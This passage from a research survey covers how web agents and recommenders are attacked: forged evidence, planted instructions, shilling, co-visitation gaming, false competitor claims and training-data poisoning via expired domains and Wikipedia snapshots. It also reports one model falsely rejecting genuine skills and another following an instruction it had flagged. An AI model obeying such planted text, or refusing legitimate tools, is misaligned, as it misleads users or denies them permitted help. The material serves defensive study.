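which is a probability of 25%. Even this is generous to a paid promoter. Someone who would praise the product whether or not it works provides no evidence at all, and the probability stays at 10%.

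A reader usually can't tell whether three reviews have one author, but even a small suspicion should have a large effect. Suppose an independent reviewer praises the product 30% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that one person wrote all three reviews. If the product doesn't work, three independent reviewers will all praise it one time in a thousand, but a single author will write three favourable reviews one time in ten, so the agreement itself suggests a single author. The combined likelihood ratio is about 5 instead of 27, and the probability that the product works is about 36% instead of the original 75%.

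Gemini-3-Flash's success rates rose with each new page much as they would if the model were treating the pages as independent evidence. The comparison is loose because the rates are shares of questions, not degrees of belief. Still, the model apparently gave less weight to exact copies but full weight to new articles that could have come from the same person. To do better, an agent would need a way to find out who is behind each page, which is the purpose of provenance checks.

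In a citation chain, the review cites the forged authority and the forum post cites both, so a careful reader can see that everything goes back to one source. This was still the most successful attack on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need both an authority and agreement among sources before they will recommend an unfamiliar product. Plain consensus misled Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro slightly more often than citation chains did, perhaps because an explicit claim to authority prompted them to check it, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

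An attacker can plant three pages with little more effort than one, but an agent that checks whether three pages are independent has to spend time doing so on every question, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

### Failed attacks and defence prompts

A yes-or-no success rate misses answers that shift towards the attacker without recommending the product. The SearchGEO team therefore had the judge rate each answer from 0 (full agreement with a reference answer) to 1 (a complete switch to the attacker's position). A neutral mention of the product scored 0.25. They then subtracted the same model's score on the same question with no planted pages.

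Among attacks counted as failures, 15.0% of citation chains still moved the score by 0.3 or more, as did 9.6% of forged-authority attacks and 8.8% of synthetic-consensus attacks. Hidden orders almost never worked, but about 2.5% of the failed ones also moved the score this much, so some of these shifts probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted this far in eight of the 264 attacks on it (3.0%), which is hard to distinguish from that variation.

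Asking the model to check its own answer looks like an unreliable remedy. On consumer technology questions, the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini and the models that had written the answers to rate how credible each answer seemed, without telling them about the attack. GPT-5.4-mini gave the successfully manipulated answers an average of 0.30 out of 1, while the models that had written them gave 0.61. The ratings were much closer for answers that had withstood an attack, at 0.75 and 0.80 respectively.

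Chen and colleagues also tried a defence prompt, a standing instruction that drew on guidance from the security organisation OWASP. The prompt told the agent to examine its sources, to look for two or three independent ones before accepting a claim, and to treat web content as potentially hostile. It helped all three models they tried:

- Gemini-3-Flash went from 31.4% to 24.6%.
- DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 20.1% to 12.9%.
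- MiniMax-M2.7 went from 17.4% to 6.1%.

On Gemini-3-Flash, the prompt stopped every attack that used hidden pseudo-evidence, but attacks using citation chains succeeded slightly more often than before, at 68.2%. A rule requiring two or three independent sources may not help much when the attacker has supplied three that look independent.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. The researchers ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with close to its default settings. Attacks succeeded less often on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7, but the success rate of forged authority on Gemini-3-Flash rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers did not establish which part of OpenClaw caused these changes, but the results show that testing a model by itself can be a poor guide to how a product built on it will behave.

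### Rejecting the real thing

Tests of resistance need to count false rejections as well as successful attacks, because a system that never recommended anything would have an attack success rate of zero. A false rejection occurs when a cautious system dismisses a genuine source, product or tool as fake or unsafe.

Chen and colleagues wrote ten high-stakes scenarios, such as booking travel or running a payroll, in which a user asks which OpenClaw skill to install. Skills are add-ons that give the OpenClaw assistant new abilities. When the search results were all genuine, GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave a useful answer, and in eight scenarios it rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of using one of its skills.

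The researchers then added three pages recommending a skill that did not exist. Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and supplied the command to install it. A user or agent that acts on the false recommendation by running the command installs whatever the attacker put there.

The same contrast appeared when the researchers extended the attack to two other skill systems. Across 18 cases, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the invented skills, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

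GPT-5.4-mini had been one of the two most resistant models on ordinary products, probably because its training had covered the leading password managers and index funds, so it relied little on the planted pages. For newly named skills, it had only the planted pages to go on. If so, its low score on familiar subjects is weak evidence of how it would handle a data void.

Something about OpenClaw combined with high stakes seems to have triggered Claude's false rejections. They disappeared in four variants of the scenarios where the skill only had to read information, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking a flight, although Claude still gave no useful answer in three of the four. Claude also made no false rejections in 11 clean tests on another agent system and on ordinary developer tools.

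### Fact-checking with false sources

SearchGEO's agents always had at least seven genuine results on the first page alongside the planted ones. Zhan and colleagues sometimes left agents with fewer, using POTEMKIN, their software for altering what an agent's tools return. They gave agents factual claims to check and made one, three or five of the ten retrieved passages false. They measured the drift rate, which is the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to give one.

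The main runs used models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. With no false passages, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. When one of every ten passages was false, the error rate rose to 40.2%. It was 55.8% with three false passages and 57.9% with five. Most of the increase came from the first false passage, so an attacker would not need to control most of the results.

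The researchers also wrote the false passages in three styles. A plain style like a news agency report gave the highest drift rate, 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for a formal style full of citations and statistics and 36.9% for an informal, hedged style. The plain style was the most effective on all five models. Zhan and colleagues suspect that training has made models resist obviously persuasive text, but not text written as plain statements of fact.

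Models also seemed to treat cautious wording as a sign that a claim was false. The researchers made pairs of passages that differed only in how confident they sounded, with phrases such as "results suggest" in one and "results prove" in the other. Models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims in the hedged version and 6.8% in the confident one. Hedging made little difference to false claims, which models got wrong 43.1% of the time when hedged and 45.7% when confident. An attacker could publish a true finding in hesitant language to make agents more likely to dismiss it.

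That result needs caution too, because the whole difference came from Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed none, and Qwen2.5 showed a small one in the other direction. The percentages also move in steps of about seven points, which suggests each model judged only around 15 true claims in each version.

POTEMKIN's other attack, the fake papers that lead an agent in circles, wastes effort without necessarily changing the agent's conclusions. The attack inserts the fakes into a real network of 9,878 academic papers, in loops of two, three or five steps. GPT-4o entered these loops in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Once inside, agents that regularly used their tools spent between 44% and 73% of their steps on fake papers. Loop length made little difference. Obvious fakes trapped agents about half as often as convincing ones, so the models had some ability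 to spot them.

Resistance to false passages did not predict resistance to traps. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict success on one kind of attack, but it did little better than chance when they applied it to the other.

They repeated part of the experiment on five newer models. With half of the passages false, the average drift rate was 42.5%, down from 58.4% for the older group. Trap entry averaged 72.7%, the same as for the four older models that used their tools enough to be worth testing. But the best of the newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got out much sooner, spending less than a fifth of their steps on fake papers.

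Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both studies tested, fell for none of SearchGEO's 264 attacks but gave the wrong verdict on 26.3% of POTEMKIN's claims. SearchGEO asked it to recommend an unknown brand, and it could safely name a familiar one instead, whereas POTEMKIN asked for a verdict on a specific claim when half of the evidence was false. Some of those errors would have happened without an attack, but a model that is good at ignoring unknown products can evidently still have trouble with a false claim that has evidence behind it.

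### How planted instructions divert agents

Research on planted instructions goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), in which Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions in outside content could compromise real applications built on language models. Most later tests measure whether an agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's.

TRAP, the benchmark in which Korgul and colleagues diverted web agents in a quarter of cases, examines what makes a planted instruction effective. The researchers used copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and wrote 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up an event in a calendar. They put hostile text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in a post or the location field of an invitation. Each text combined one of seven principles of persuasion with one of five techniques for manipulating language models,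 which gave 630 combinations across the 18 tasks. The attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link leading to another site.

GPT-5 clicked least often and DeepSeek-R1 most often. LLaMA 4 Maverick had the second-lowest click rate, at 17%, but it completed only 22% of its tasks when it wasn't under attack, so its low click rate may partly reflect limited ability rather than resistance.

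Small details of presentation had large effects. In a controlled comparison on the Gmail copy, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked planted buttons 66% of the time and planted links 9% of the time, and two other models showed a similar gap. Mentioning the user's task also made attacks more successful. When the researchers changed a generic phrase about viewing "the content" to one about the details of the event, the attack success rate on a calendar task rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. They tested this change on only two tasks, both chosen because they were especially vulnerable.

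Telling the model to ignore its instructions was the least productive technique, accounting for only 11.6% of successful attacks. Some of the more productive techniques relied on invented circumstances. One text posed as an administrator's notice that nobody could view the event without first accepting some terms. This is a planted instruction, but it depends on false evidence, because clicking the button to accept would be reasonable if the notice were genuine. A model that has learned to reject orders may still click if it treats the button as part of the website.

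Attacks that work on a strong model tend to work on weaker ones. On average, 82.5% of the texts that diverted GPT-5 also diverted each of the other models, compared with 39.1% of the texts that diverted DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who does not know which agent will read a page could therefore develop the text against the most resistant one.

### Scores on newer models

TRAP's models date from 2025, and developers have since made a great deal of progress, which they report in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of planted-instruction attacks, up from 96.23%. Failures fell from about 38 in a thousand to about two. OpenAI credits adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red produces hostile text and the model learns to resist it while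 still completing legitimate tasks. GPT-Red also supplied the attacks in this test, so an attacker with a different style might do better. OpenAI retired two older tests because recent models scored near the maximum on them.

Anthropic has reported similar gains. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. The true rate could still be about 2%, if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind.

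Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

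Even that increase is slower than it would be if attempts were independent. With an independent 17.8% chance each time, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 86% of the time. The actual figure was still below that after 200 attempts, so some cases must have been easy for the attacker while others resisted every attempt, a difference that an average rate per attempt hides.

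The system-card scores measure resistance to orders, not whether the same models would believe a forged study. SearchGEO suggests that a model can resist orders and still often be persuaded by false evidence. Gemini-3-Flash obeyed only one hidden order in 44, but three agreeing pages persuaded it 32 times in 44.

### Planted instructions on the live web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang measured how common planted instructions are on websites. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 telltale phrases. After excluding tutorials and news articles about the subject, they found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

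In Common Crawl, the website's own operator wrote about 81% of these instructions, and people commenting on forums, blogs or social media wrote less than 2%. Many were attempts to frustrate scrapers, the programs that copy web content in bulk, and most had little to do with deceiving the public. The largest group, with 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by getting it to produce junk such as random numbers. Another group of 4,093 was meant to stop it from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, and a group of 3,096 was meant to expose automated visitors. The groups overlap.

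There were also 1,521 instructions meant to improve somebody's reputation by promoting products, asking for favourable reviews or recommending job candidates. One website used a notice on 540 pages to declare itself the authoritative source on its subject and order AI systems to trust no other. Only 13 instructions were meant to steal information. Website operators who want to annoy scrapers can still harm an honest user by accident, since an agent that reads the page for that user may get the same junk.

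About 87% of the instructions were invisible to an ordinary visitor. Most were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, and others were in tiny or low-contrast text. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction then.

Khodayari and colleagues then gave 100 of the pages to 13 models and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction 3.9% of the time when software had reduced the page to plain text, and 1.1% of the time when they received the page's code. Small models followed it 8.0% of the time with plain text. The code shows where text is hidden, which may help a model recognise that something is wrong. But the rate with page code is also low partly because about a fifth of those runs ended in an error, mostly when the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction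 and followed it anyway.

The instructions on real websites are thus much less effective than those in TRAP, probably in part because they are crudely worded. Nearly all of them tried to override the model's task directly, which was TRAP's weakest technique. But more skilful attackers may be arriving. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026.

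The count is a lower bound because it would miss any attacker who avoided the listed phrases. It also leaves out false evidence, such as a forged review or a fake help line, which contains no instructions to an AI system and so no telltale phrase to search for.

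## Steering recommenders and agents that choose among options

Many recommenders choose what to show one person from records of what other people clicked, watched, bought or rated, without reading the items themselves. To steer them, an attacker has to fake that behaviour, whereas an attacker who plants a web page has to persuade the language model that reads it.

### Fake profiles

The standard method is collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. In one common version, the system keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. To predict how user u would rate item i, it takes the users v who have already rated the item and gives more weight to those whose other ratings resemble u's:

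r̂(u, i) = r̄(u) + Σ s(u, v) · [r(v, i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |s(u, v)|

Here r̄ is a user's average rating, s(u, v) measures how similar two users are, and both sums run over the users who rated the item. The formula does not distinguish ratings by real customers from ratings by scripts. An attacker can create accounts that rate popular items as most people do, which makes them similar to many real users, and then have those accounts give one item the top rating.

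Suppose user u's average rating is 3, and two users equally similar to u each rated the item one point below their own average. The predicted rating is then 2. Adding two fake profiles that are just as similar to u and rate the item two points above their own average raises the prediction to 3.5. With 20 such real users instead of two, the same fake profiles would raise it only to about 2.3.

Researchers call this a shilling attack, or profile injection. A push attack promotes the target, and a nuke attack demotes it. *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) describes two early designs, RandomBot and AverageBot. RandomBot fills its profile with random ratings, while AverageBot gives each item a rating close to that item's average. AverageBot needs more information about the site, but its profiles are similar to more real users.

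Neither bot behaves much like a person. People who loved one film in a series tend to rate the next one highly too, and *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) criticises earlier attacks for ignoring such correlations. Later attacks use machine learning to generate more realistic profiles. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) does this against systems whose workings the attacker cannot see, and notes that Sony, Amazon and eBay have reported suffering shilling attacks.

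A single fake profile can be enough to steer a recommender, according to *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024). *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) presents such an attack. A single profile probably has the most effect where few real people have rated the target item.

Some newer recommenders include a language model that reads titles, descriptions and reviews. A seller can try to steer these systems by rewording a description, which requires no fake accounts. Fake behaviour can still mislead the parts that learn from behaviour.

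### Items viewed together

Many shops and video sites show a list of items that other people viewed along with the current one. The simplest way to build the list is to count joint visits, meaning cases in which the same person viewed both items. Suppose that the system has these counts for items viewed with item A:

| Item | Joint visits with A | Total visits to the item | Joint visits as a share of total |
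|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120 | 2,000 | 6% |
| C | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| D | 80 | 400 | 20% |

If the system ranks by joint visits alone, the order is B, C, D. An attacker needs 101 fake joint visits, one more than C has, to put an unknown item second, and 121 to put it first. A script can produce them by opening A and then the attacker's item from many accounts.

Even when nobody is cheating, ranking by raw counts puts very popular items beside almost everything, because people who viewed A also viewed whatever was popular that week. Developers therefore often divide each item's joint visits with A by that item's total visits. That reverses the order to D, C, B, which may be a better guide to what goes with A.

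It also makes the attack much cheaper. Suppose that the attacker's item has 20 genuine visits, none of them from people who viewed A. Each fake joint visit adds one to both the joint count and the total, so after f fake visits the item's share is f / (20 + f). To take first place, the item has to beat D:

f / (20 + f) > 80 / 400

This holds when f is greater than 5, so six fake joint visits are enough (6/26, or about 23%). An item with no genuine visits would need only one fake joint visit, since 1/1 is 100%. A popular item with 2,000 genuine visits and no connection to A would need 501.

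Real systems therefore require a minimum number of joint visits before an item appears in the list. If the minimum is 50, the attacker has to fake 50 visits instead of six. The minimum also keeps out legitimate items that are new or have a small audience, so a shop cannot raise it very far without hurting small sellers.

A gentler method is to add a constant to every total. With a constant of 100, D's share falls to 80/500, or 16%, and the attacker's item needs 23 fake joint visits. An item with no history needs 20 instead of one.

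An attacker can also demote a rival under the ratio rule without visiting item A. If a script visits D alone 401 times, D's share drops from 80/400 to 80/801, just below C's 10%. Someone checking the traffic to A would see nothing unusual.

### TikTok and the 2024 Romanian election

TikTok's main feed recommends videos to each viewer based partly on how other people responded to them. In 2024, possible steering of that feed became a constitutional issue in Romania. Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November. On 2 December, Romania's Constitutional Court ruled against annulling that round. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the Interior Ministry, and on 6 December the Constitutional Court (2024) unanimously annulled the entire election. Verfassungsblog's *The Second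 Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning".

Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024) summarises the notes. The Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) wrote that the campaign's network initially consisted of 25,000 TikTok accounts, which became very active two weeks before the vote. Organisers on the messaging service Telegram tried to exploit TikTok's algorithms by telling supporters how to behave on the platform and which emoji and messages to post. The SRI also wrote that one donor had spent more than €1 million on the campaign. TikTok confirmed that he had paid $381,000 to users promoting Georgescu. According to VSquare, prosecutors later charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery.

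The Interior Ministry described a less direct method, in which more than 100 influencers with over eight million active followers combined took part in a campaign whose videos carried general hashtags about the election. Most did not know they were promoting a particular candidate. The candidate's supporters commented on the videos, and the ministry found signs of fake accounts created only to post such comments.

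But the ministry also reported that it had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, the day of the vote. Views surged into the hundreds of millions after 25 November. This fits poorly with the simple explanation that bots drove the first-round result.

The Court relied on the declassified notes and found that an aggressive campaign had misused social media algorithms and misinformed voters (Dobrescu, 2025, *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*). It also found that the candidate had received preferential treatment on those platforms, and that his declared campaign budget of zero contradicted the evidence in the notes.

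TikTok rejected the charge of preferential treatment and reported no evidence of a covert influence operation in the weeks around the vote (Romania Insider, *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*). It also told the European Commission that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of the 25,000-account network. That reply became public through *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), in which Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee accuse the Commission of censorship. TikTok's denial does not settle whether the network existed.

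In November, TikTok detected 78 coordinated accounts promoting Georgescu and 12 promoting another candidate, Mircea Geoană, according to bne IntelliNews' *TikTok reports intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania*. A network of 27,217 accounts also used a commercial supplier of fake engagement to post comments in favour of Georgescu and the AUR party. This network is similar in size to the one the SRI described, but TikTok reported it for December, after the first round, so it does not confirm what the SRI wrote about the weeks before the vote.

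Sources also disagree about who was behind the campaign. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* cites a Politico analysis that concluded the declassified documents strongly suggest, but do not directly state, that Russia tried to swing the election. The House Judiciary Committee's staff point instead to media reports, based on evidence from Romania's tax authority, that another Romanian party funded the campaign. President Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in May 2025, replied that Russian interference was part of a broader campaign and "not limited to a single social media platform" (Ernst, 2026, *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections*).

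Even if everyone agreed about the accounts and the money, the effect of the coordinated activity would remain unknown. In the notation A(q, e), measuring it means comparing what TikTok's feed showed people with what it would have shown them without that activity. The counts of accounts, payments and views in the declassified notes don't measure this difference. TikTok could estimate it by removing the suspect interactions from its records and ranking the videos again, but it would still be hard to tell how many people changed their vote because of what they saw. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024) similarly points out that nobody can know whether stronger measures would have changed the result.

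Only part of the campaign was shilling in the strict sense. The fake accounts that liked and shared videos were equivalent to the fake profiles used in shilling, but the Telegram volunteers were real people who had agreed to act together, and the influencers were real people with real followers. A system that detects fake accounts would miss both groups.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that obliges large platforms to assess and limit systemic risks. The proceedings cover the manipulation of TikTok's recommender by coordinated or automated activity, and TikTok's policies on political advertising (SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024)). The case is still open, and on 8 October 2026 a Commission spokesman said it was still requesting a large amount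 of evidence from TikTok, which could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover (DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026)).

In a separate, later case, the Commission published preliminary findings on 6 November 2026 that TikTok's recommender may break the same law by repeatedly showing people similar harmful material. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) describes this as the first time the Commission has reached such a view of a social media platform's recommender. The findings concern how the feed is designed to treat users, not whether outsiders manipulated it during an election.

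### Preference manipulation

An agent that picks a product, a tool or a piece of software usually reads a short list of entries, each written by someone who wants the agent to choose theirs. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) studied what they call preference manipulation attacks, in which one of those parties writes for the model instead of for human readers. The attacker adds text to its own web page or plugin description that leads the model to favour its offering over the others.

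The attack worked on commercial search engines that use language models and on models that choose among plugins (add-ons that let a model use outside services). In the largest effect found, a manipulated plugin was 7.2 times as likely to be selected as a comparable competitor. The planted text could also include an instruction not to mention it, so the user would see a recommendation with no hint of the reason.

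Nestaas and colleagues also examined what happens when rivals copy the attack. Once one seller uses it, the others have an incentive to do the same, but every product loses visibility in the search results as more sellers join in. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, since each seller gains by manipulating the model but all of them end up worse off than if nobody had.

Most of these attacks used planted instructions, which newer models resist much better than older ones. Nestaas and colleagues acknowledged that they could not clearly distinguish ordinary search engine optimization from manipulation when a text persuades without giving instructions, because the answer may depend on whether the text is true.

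### A false sentence about a competitor

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests an attack that contains no instruction. A publisher writes only its own entry in a software catalogue, under its own name, and includes a false sentence about a competing package.

In their main example, a coding agent has to add a library to a program and finds two candidates, connreef and poolwarden. The fields the catalogue supplies favour connreef. Connreef's latest release is 14 months newer, and it has 4,210,000 weekly downloads against poolwarden's 61,000. But poolwarden's description includes the claims that it is the maintained successor to connreef and that connreef is frozen. The agent acknowledges that poolwarden's release is older but installs poolwarden anyway.

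The researchers wrote 30 such pairs and presented each one three times, varying how strongly the catalogue's fields favoured the honest package. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 90 cases, and the open model gpt-oss-120b did so in 66 (73%). Neither model chose the attacker's package in any of the 180 control cases, which left out the false sentence.

The researchers then tested 13 more models on 24 of the pairs, with 72 cases for most models and 24 for the two most expensive. The attack succeeded in 50.7% of the 840 decisions, but the rate varied widely between models. Mistral Nemo chose the attacker's package 87.5% of the time, while GPT-5.5 never did.

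In a separate test, models had to call an installation tool instead of naming their choice. In 72 cases, GPT-5.5 again never selected the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 selected it 43 times (59.7%). However, in SearchGEO's tests, GPT-5.5 had accepted nearly all of the fabricated skills and an older Claude model had accepted none. This difference may be because GPT-5.5 relies more on structured data, such as release dates, which the software catalogue supplied and the skill tests largely did not.

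Results also differed between asking a model to name a package and having it install one. For gpt-oss-120b, the outcome changed in 26.4% of cases, in both directions. A tester who only asks an agent what it would choose can therefore misjudge what it would do.

More precise user instructions helped somewhat. When the user asked for the package that was actively maintained, the attack on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite succeeded in all 72 cases. When the user asked for the package with the more recent release date that was not marked as deprecated, it succeeded in 45 (62.5%). In one reply, the model compared the two dates correctly but chose the older package because the description called it the successor.

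Digital signatures did little to stop the attack, which succeeded in 69 of 72 cases when the attacker's entry had a valid signature and in all 72 when it had none. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, even though a signature shows only who published a package and not whether the publisher's claims about other packages are true.

### Shopping agents

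The same attack was much weaker on one set of shopping tasks. Louck and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b choose between real Amazon listings by star rating and added false claims about the competing product. Claims that disputed the meaning of its rating changed four of 59 choices (6.8%), and claims about its condition or origin changed two (3.4%).

Claims about availability were far more effective. In an earlier paper on agents that make payments, the researchers had used 90 scenarios in which a seller falsely claimed that a cheaper product was discontinued and that its own more expensive product was the replacement. These claims succeeded in 73.3% of scenarios. When the researchers reran the scenarios on gpt-oss-120b, the model chose the promoted product in 15 of them even without the claim. The claim changed the model's choice in 39 of the other 75 (52%).

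Louck and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent can check. A listing displays a star rating, so the agent can see the number when a seller disputes it, but no field shows whether the manufacturer has discontinued the product. This explanation fits the shopping results but is incomplete, because the attack on software packages often worked even when the user named a field the agent could read.

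The rerun is also less independent than it looks. *Standing, Not Truth* attributes the 90 scenarios to "another group", but its reference list lists the same three authors for the earlier paper.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measures what shopping agents respond to when nobody is lying. It introduces ACES, a mock shop in which an agent looks at a page of products, picks one and explains its choice. The researchers varied platform tags and product characteristics at random so that they could trace changes in the agent's choices to changes on the page. They then let a seller adjust its product description in response, and found that small changes in wording could bring substantial gains in market share. Because the seller can do this without writing anything false, it is hard to tell an attack from competent marketing.

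Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate and pay, and other agents act for businesses. The customers' agents strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Business agents that negotiate, like the haggling seller, fall outside environment-only attacks, but a seller who only writes a listing could benefit from a similar bias if agents also favour whatever appears first on a page.

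### Deciding who may make a claim

A catalogue cannot easily check whether connreef is frozen, because that depends on its maintainers' plans. It does know who published each entry. Louck and colleagues therefore propose checking whether the publisher has standing to make a claim, meaning that its identity entitles it to speak on that subject. For a claim of type p, made by publisher s about package u, the rule is:

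the claim is admissible if s = u, or if s ∈ AUTHORITY(p)

A publisher may make claims about its own package. Others may make claims about it only if the catalogue has authorised them for that type of claim, as it might authorise a security team to report vulnerabilities. Poolwarden's claim that connreef is frozen breaks this rule whether or not it is true. The rule is exact, but the software can still make mistakes because it relies on a language model to find such claims in the descriptions.

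The researchers compared several things a catalogue could do with a suspect claim. These results are for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite:

| What the catalogue does | Attacks that still succeed | Honest choices that change |
|---|---|---|
| Presents each description as a statement by its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warns that nobody has checked claims about other packages | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Marks the suspect sentence as unverified and not to be relied on | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
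| Deletes the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Deletes every description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

Telling the model who made the claim made no difference to the attack. It repeated that the claim came from the publisher and then reasoned as if it were true. Marking the sentence that contained the claim worked much better, but it sometimes backfired. In the attacks that still succeeded, the model could mistake the catalogue's note about the claim for an official warning about the honest package.

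Deleting the sentence worked less well on other models. Of the 426 attacks that had succeeded on the 13-model panel, 44 (10.3%) still led the model to choose the attacker's package after the deletion. Some of those choices had little to do with the planted text, because models still chose the package in 28 cases when the researchers deleted the whole description. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that attacks would survive on at most one model, but they survived on seven.

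The check rarely interfered with honest publishers. It flagged six of 645 pairs of real entries (0.9%), mostly in the npm software catalogue. Three of the five flagged npm entries made claims about a competitor, such as being faster, but removing the text of any of the five did not change the agent's choice. The search therefore found the kind of statement the attack relies on, but no working attack. The researchers wrote all of the false claims used in the experiments.

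The rule has two important gaps. It lets a publisher lie about its own package, which is how the strongest published attack on tool selection works. It can also block a true warning that a competing package is unsafe, unless the person giving the warning has the catalogue's authorisation.

### Volume and wording

Attacks on behaviour data depend mainly on volume. In the co-visitation example, to take second place an attacker needs one more joint visit than C has, and that number rises as honest visitors add to C's count. The Google Maps handcart was limited in the same way, since it needed an otherwise empty street.

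Attacks on listings depend on wording, and the amount of honest data may hardly matter. It would take more than 4.1 million fake weekly downloads for poolwarden to overtake connreef. One false sentence had the same effect on the agent, even though the agent could see the true download figures.

An attacker who knows a ranking formula can calculate how many fake visits are needed to manipulate it. The effect of a sentence planted for a model to read is much harder to predict because it depends on the model, and a company that switches models may remove the weakness or introduce it.

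Thousands of accounts that act together have similar ages, schedules and targets, so a platform can look for these similarities even when each account seems normal. A false product description, by contrast, may involve one genuine account and a single edit, and the platform can find it only by reading the description's claims.

Attackers can exploit product reviews in two ways. They can use fake accounts to raise a product's average rating, or they can post a single review that tells a shopping agent the competing product has been recalled. A shop that removes fake accounts will protect the average, but it may leave that review in place if a real customer wrote it.

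## Effects that last: poisoned training data and poisoned memory

A shop can delete a false product description, but that won't undo its effects on an AI system that has already learned from the text or made a note of it. Text in a model's training data can affect everyone who uses the model, while text in the memory an assistant keeps about one user can affect that person's later conversations.

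### From a web page to a trained model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Planted text gets into pretraining data only if a crawler copies the page and the software that extracts readable text from the page's code keeps the planted passage. The page must then pass filters that discard pages that look like spam, repeat other pages or are in the wrong language.

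Researchers studying poisoning long assumed that the attacker's text was already in the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate in practice how an outsider could put it there.

One of their methods works on image datasets such as LAION-400M, a list of web addresses with captions. Users download the images themselves, often when the list is years old. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can serve any image from it. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60.

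The researchers bought expired domains that ten datasets linked to and logged the requests they received. They served no images, but they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads over six months. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy mislabelled a chosen image 60% of the time.

Their other method uses Wikipedia, which developers download as periodic snapshots. Volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was in an article when the software copied it. The software copied articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict when it would copy an article to within about half an hour. They estimated from 18 months of past edits that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. The median for other languages was 8.2%. Blocking editors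 and limiting rapid edits would lower both figures.

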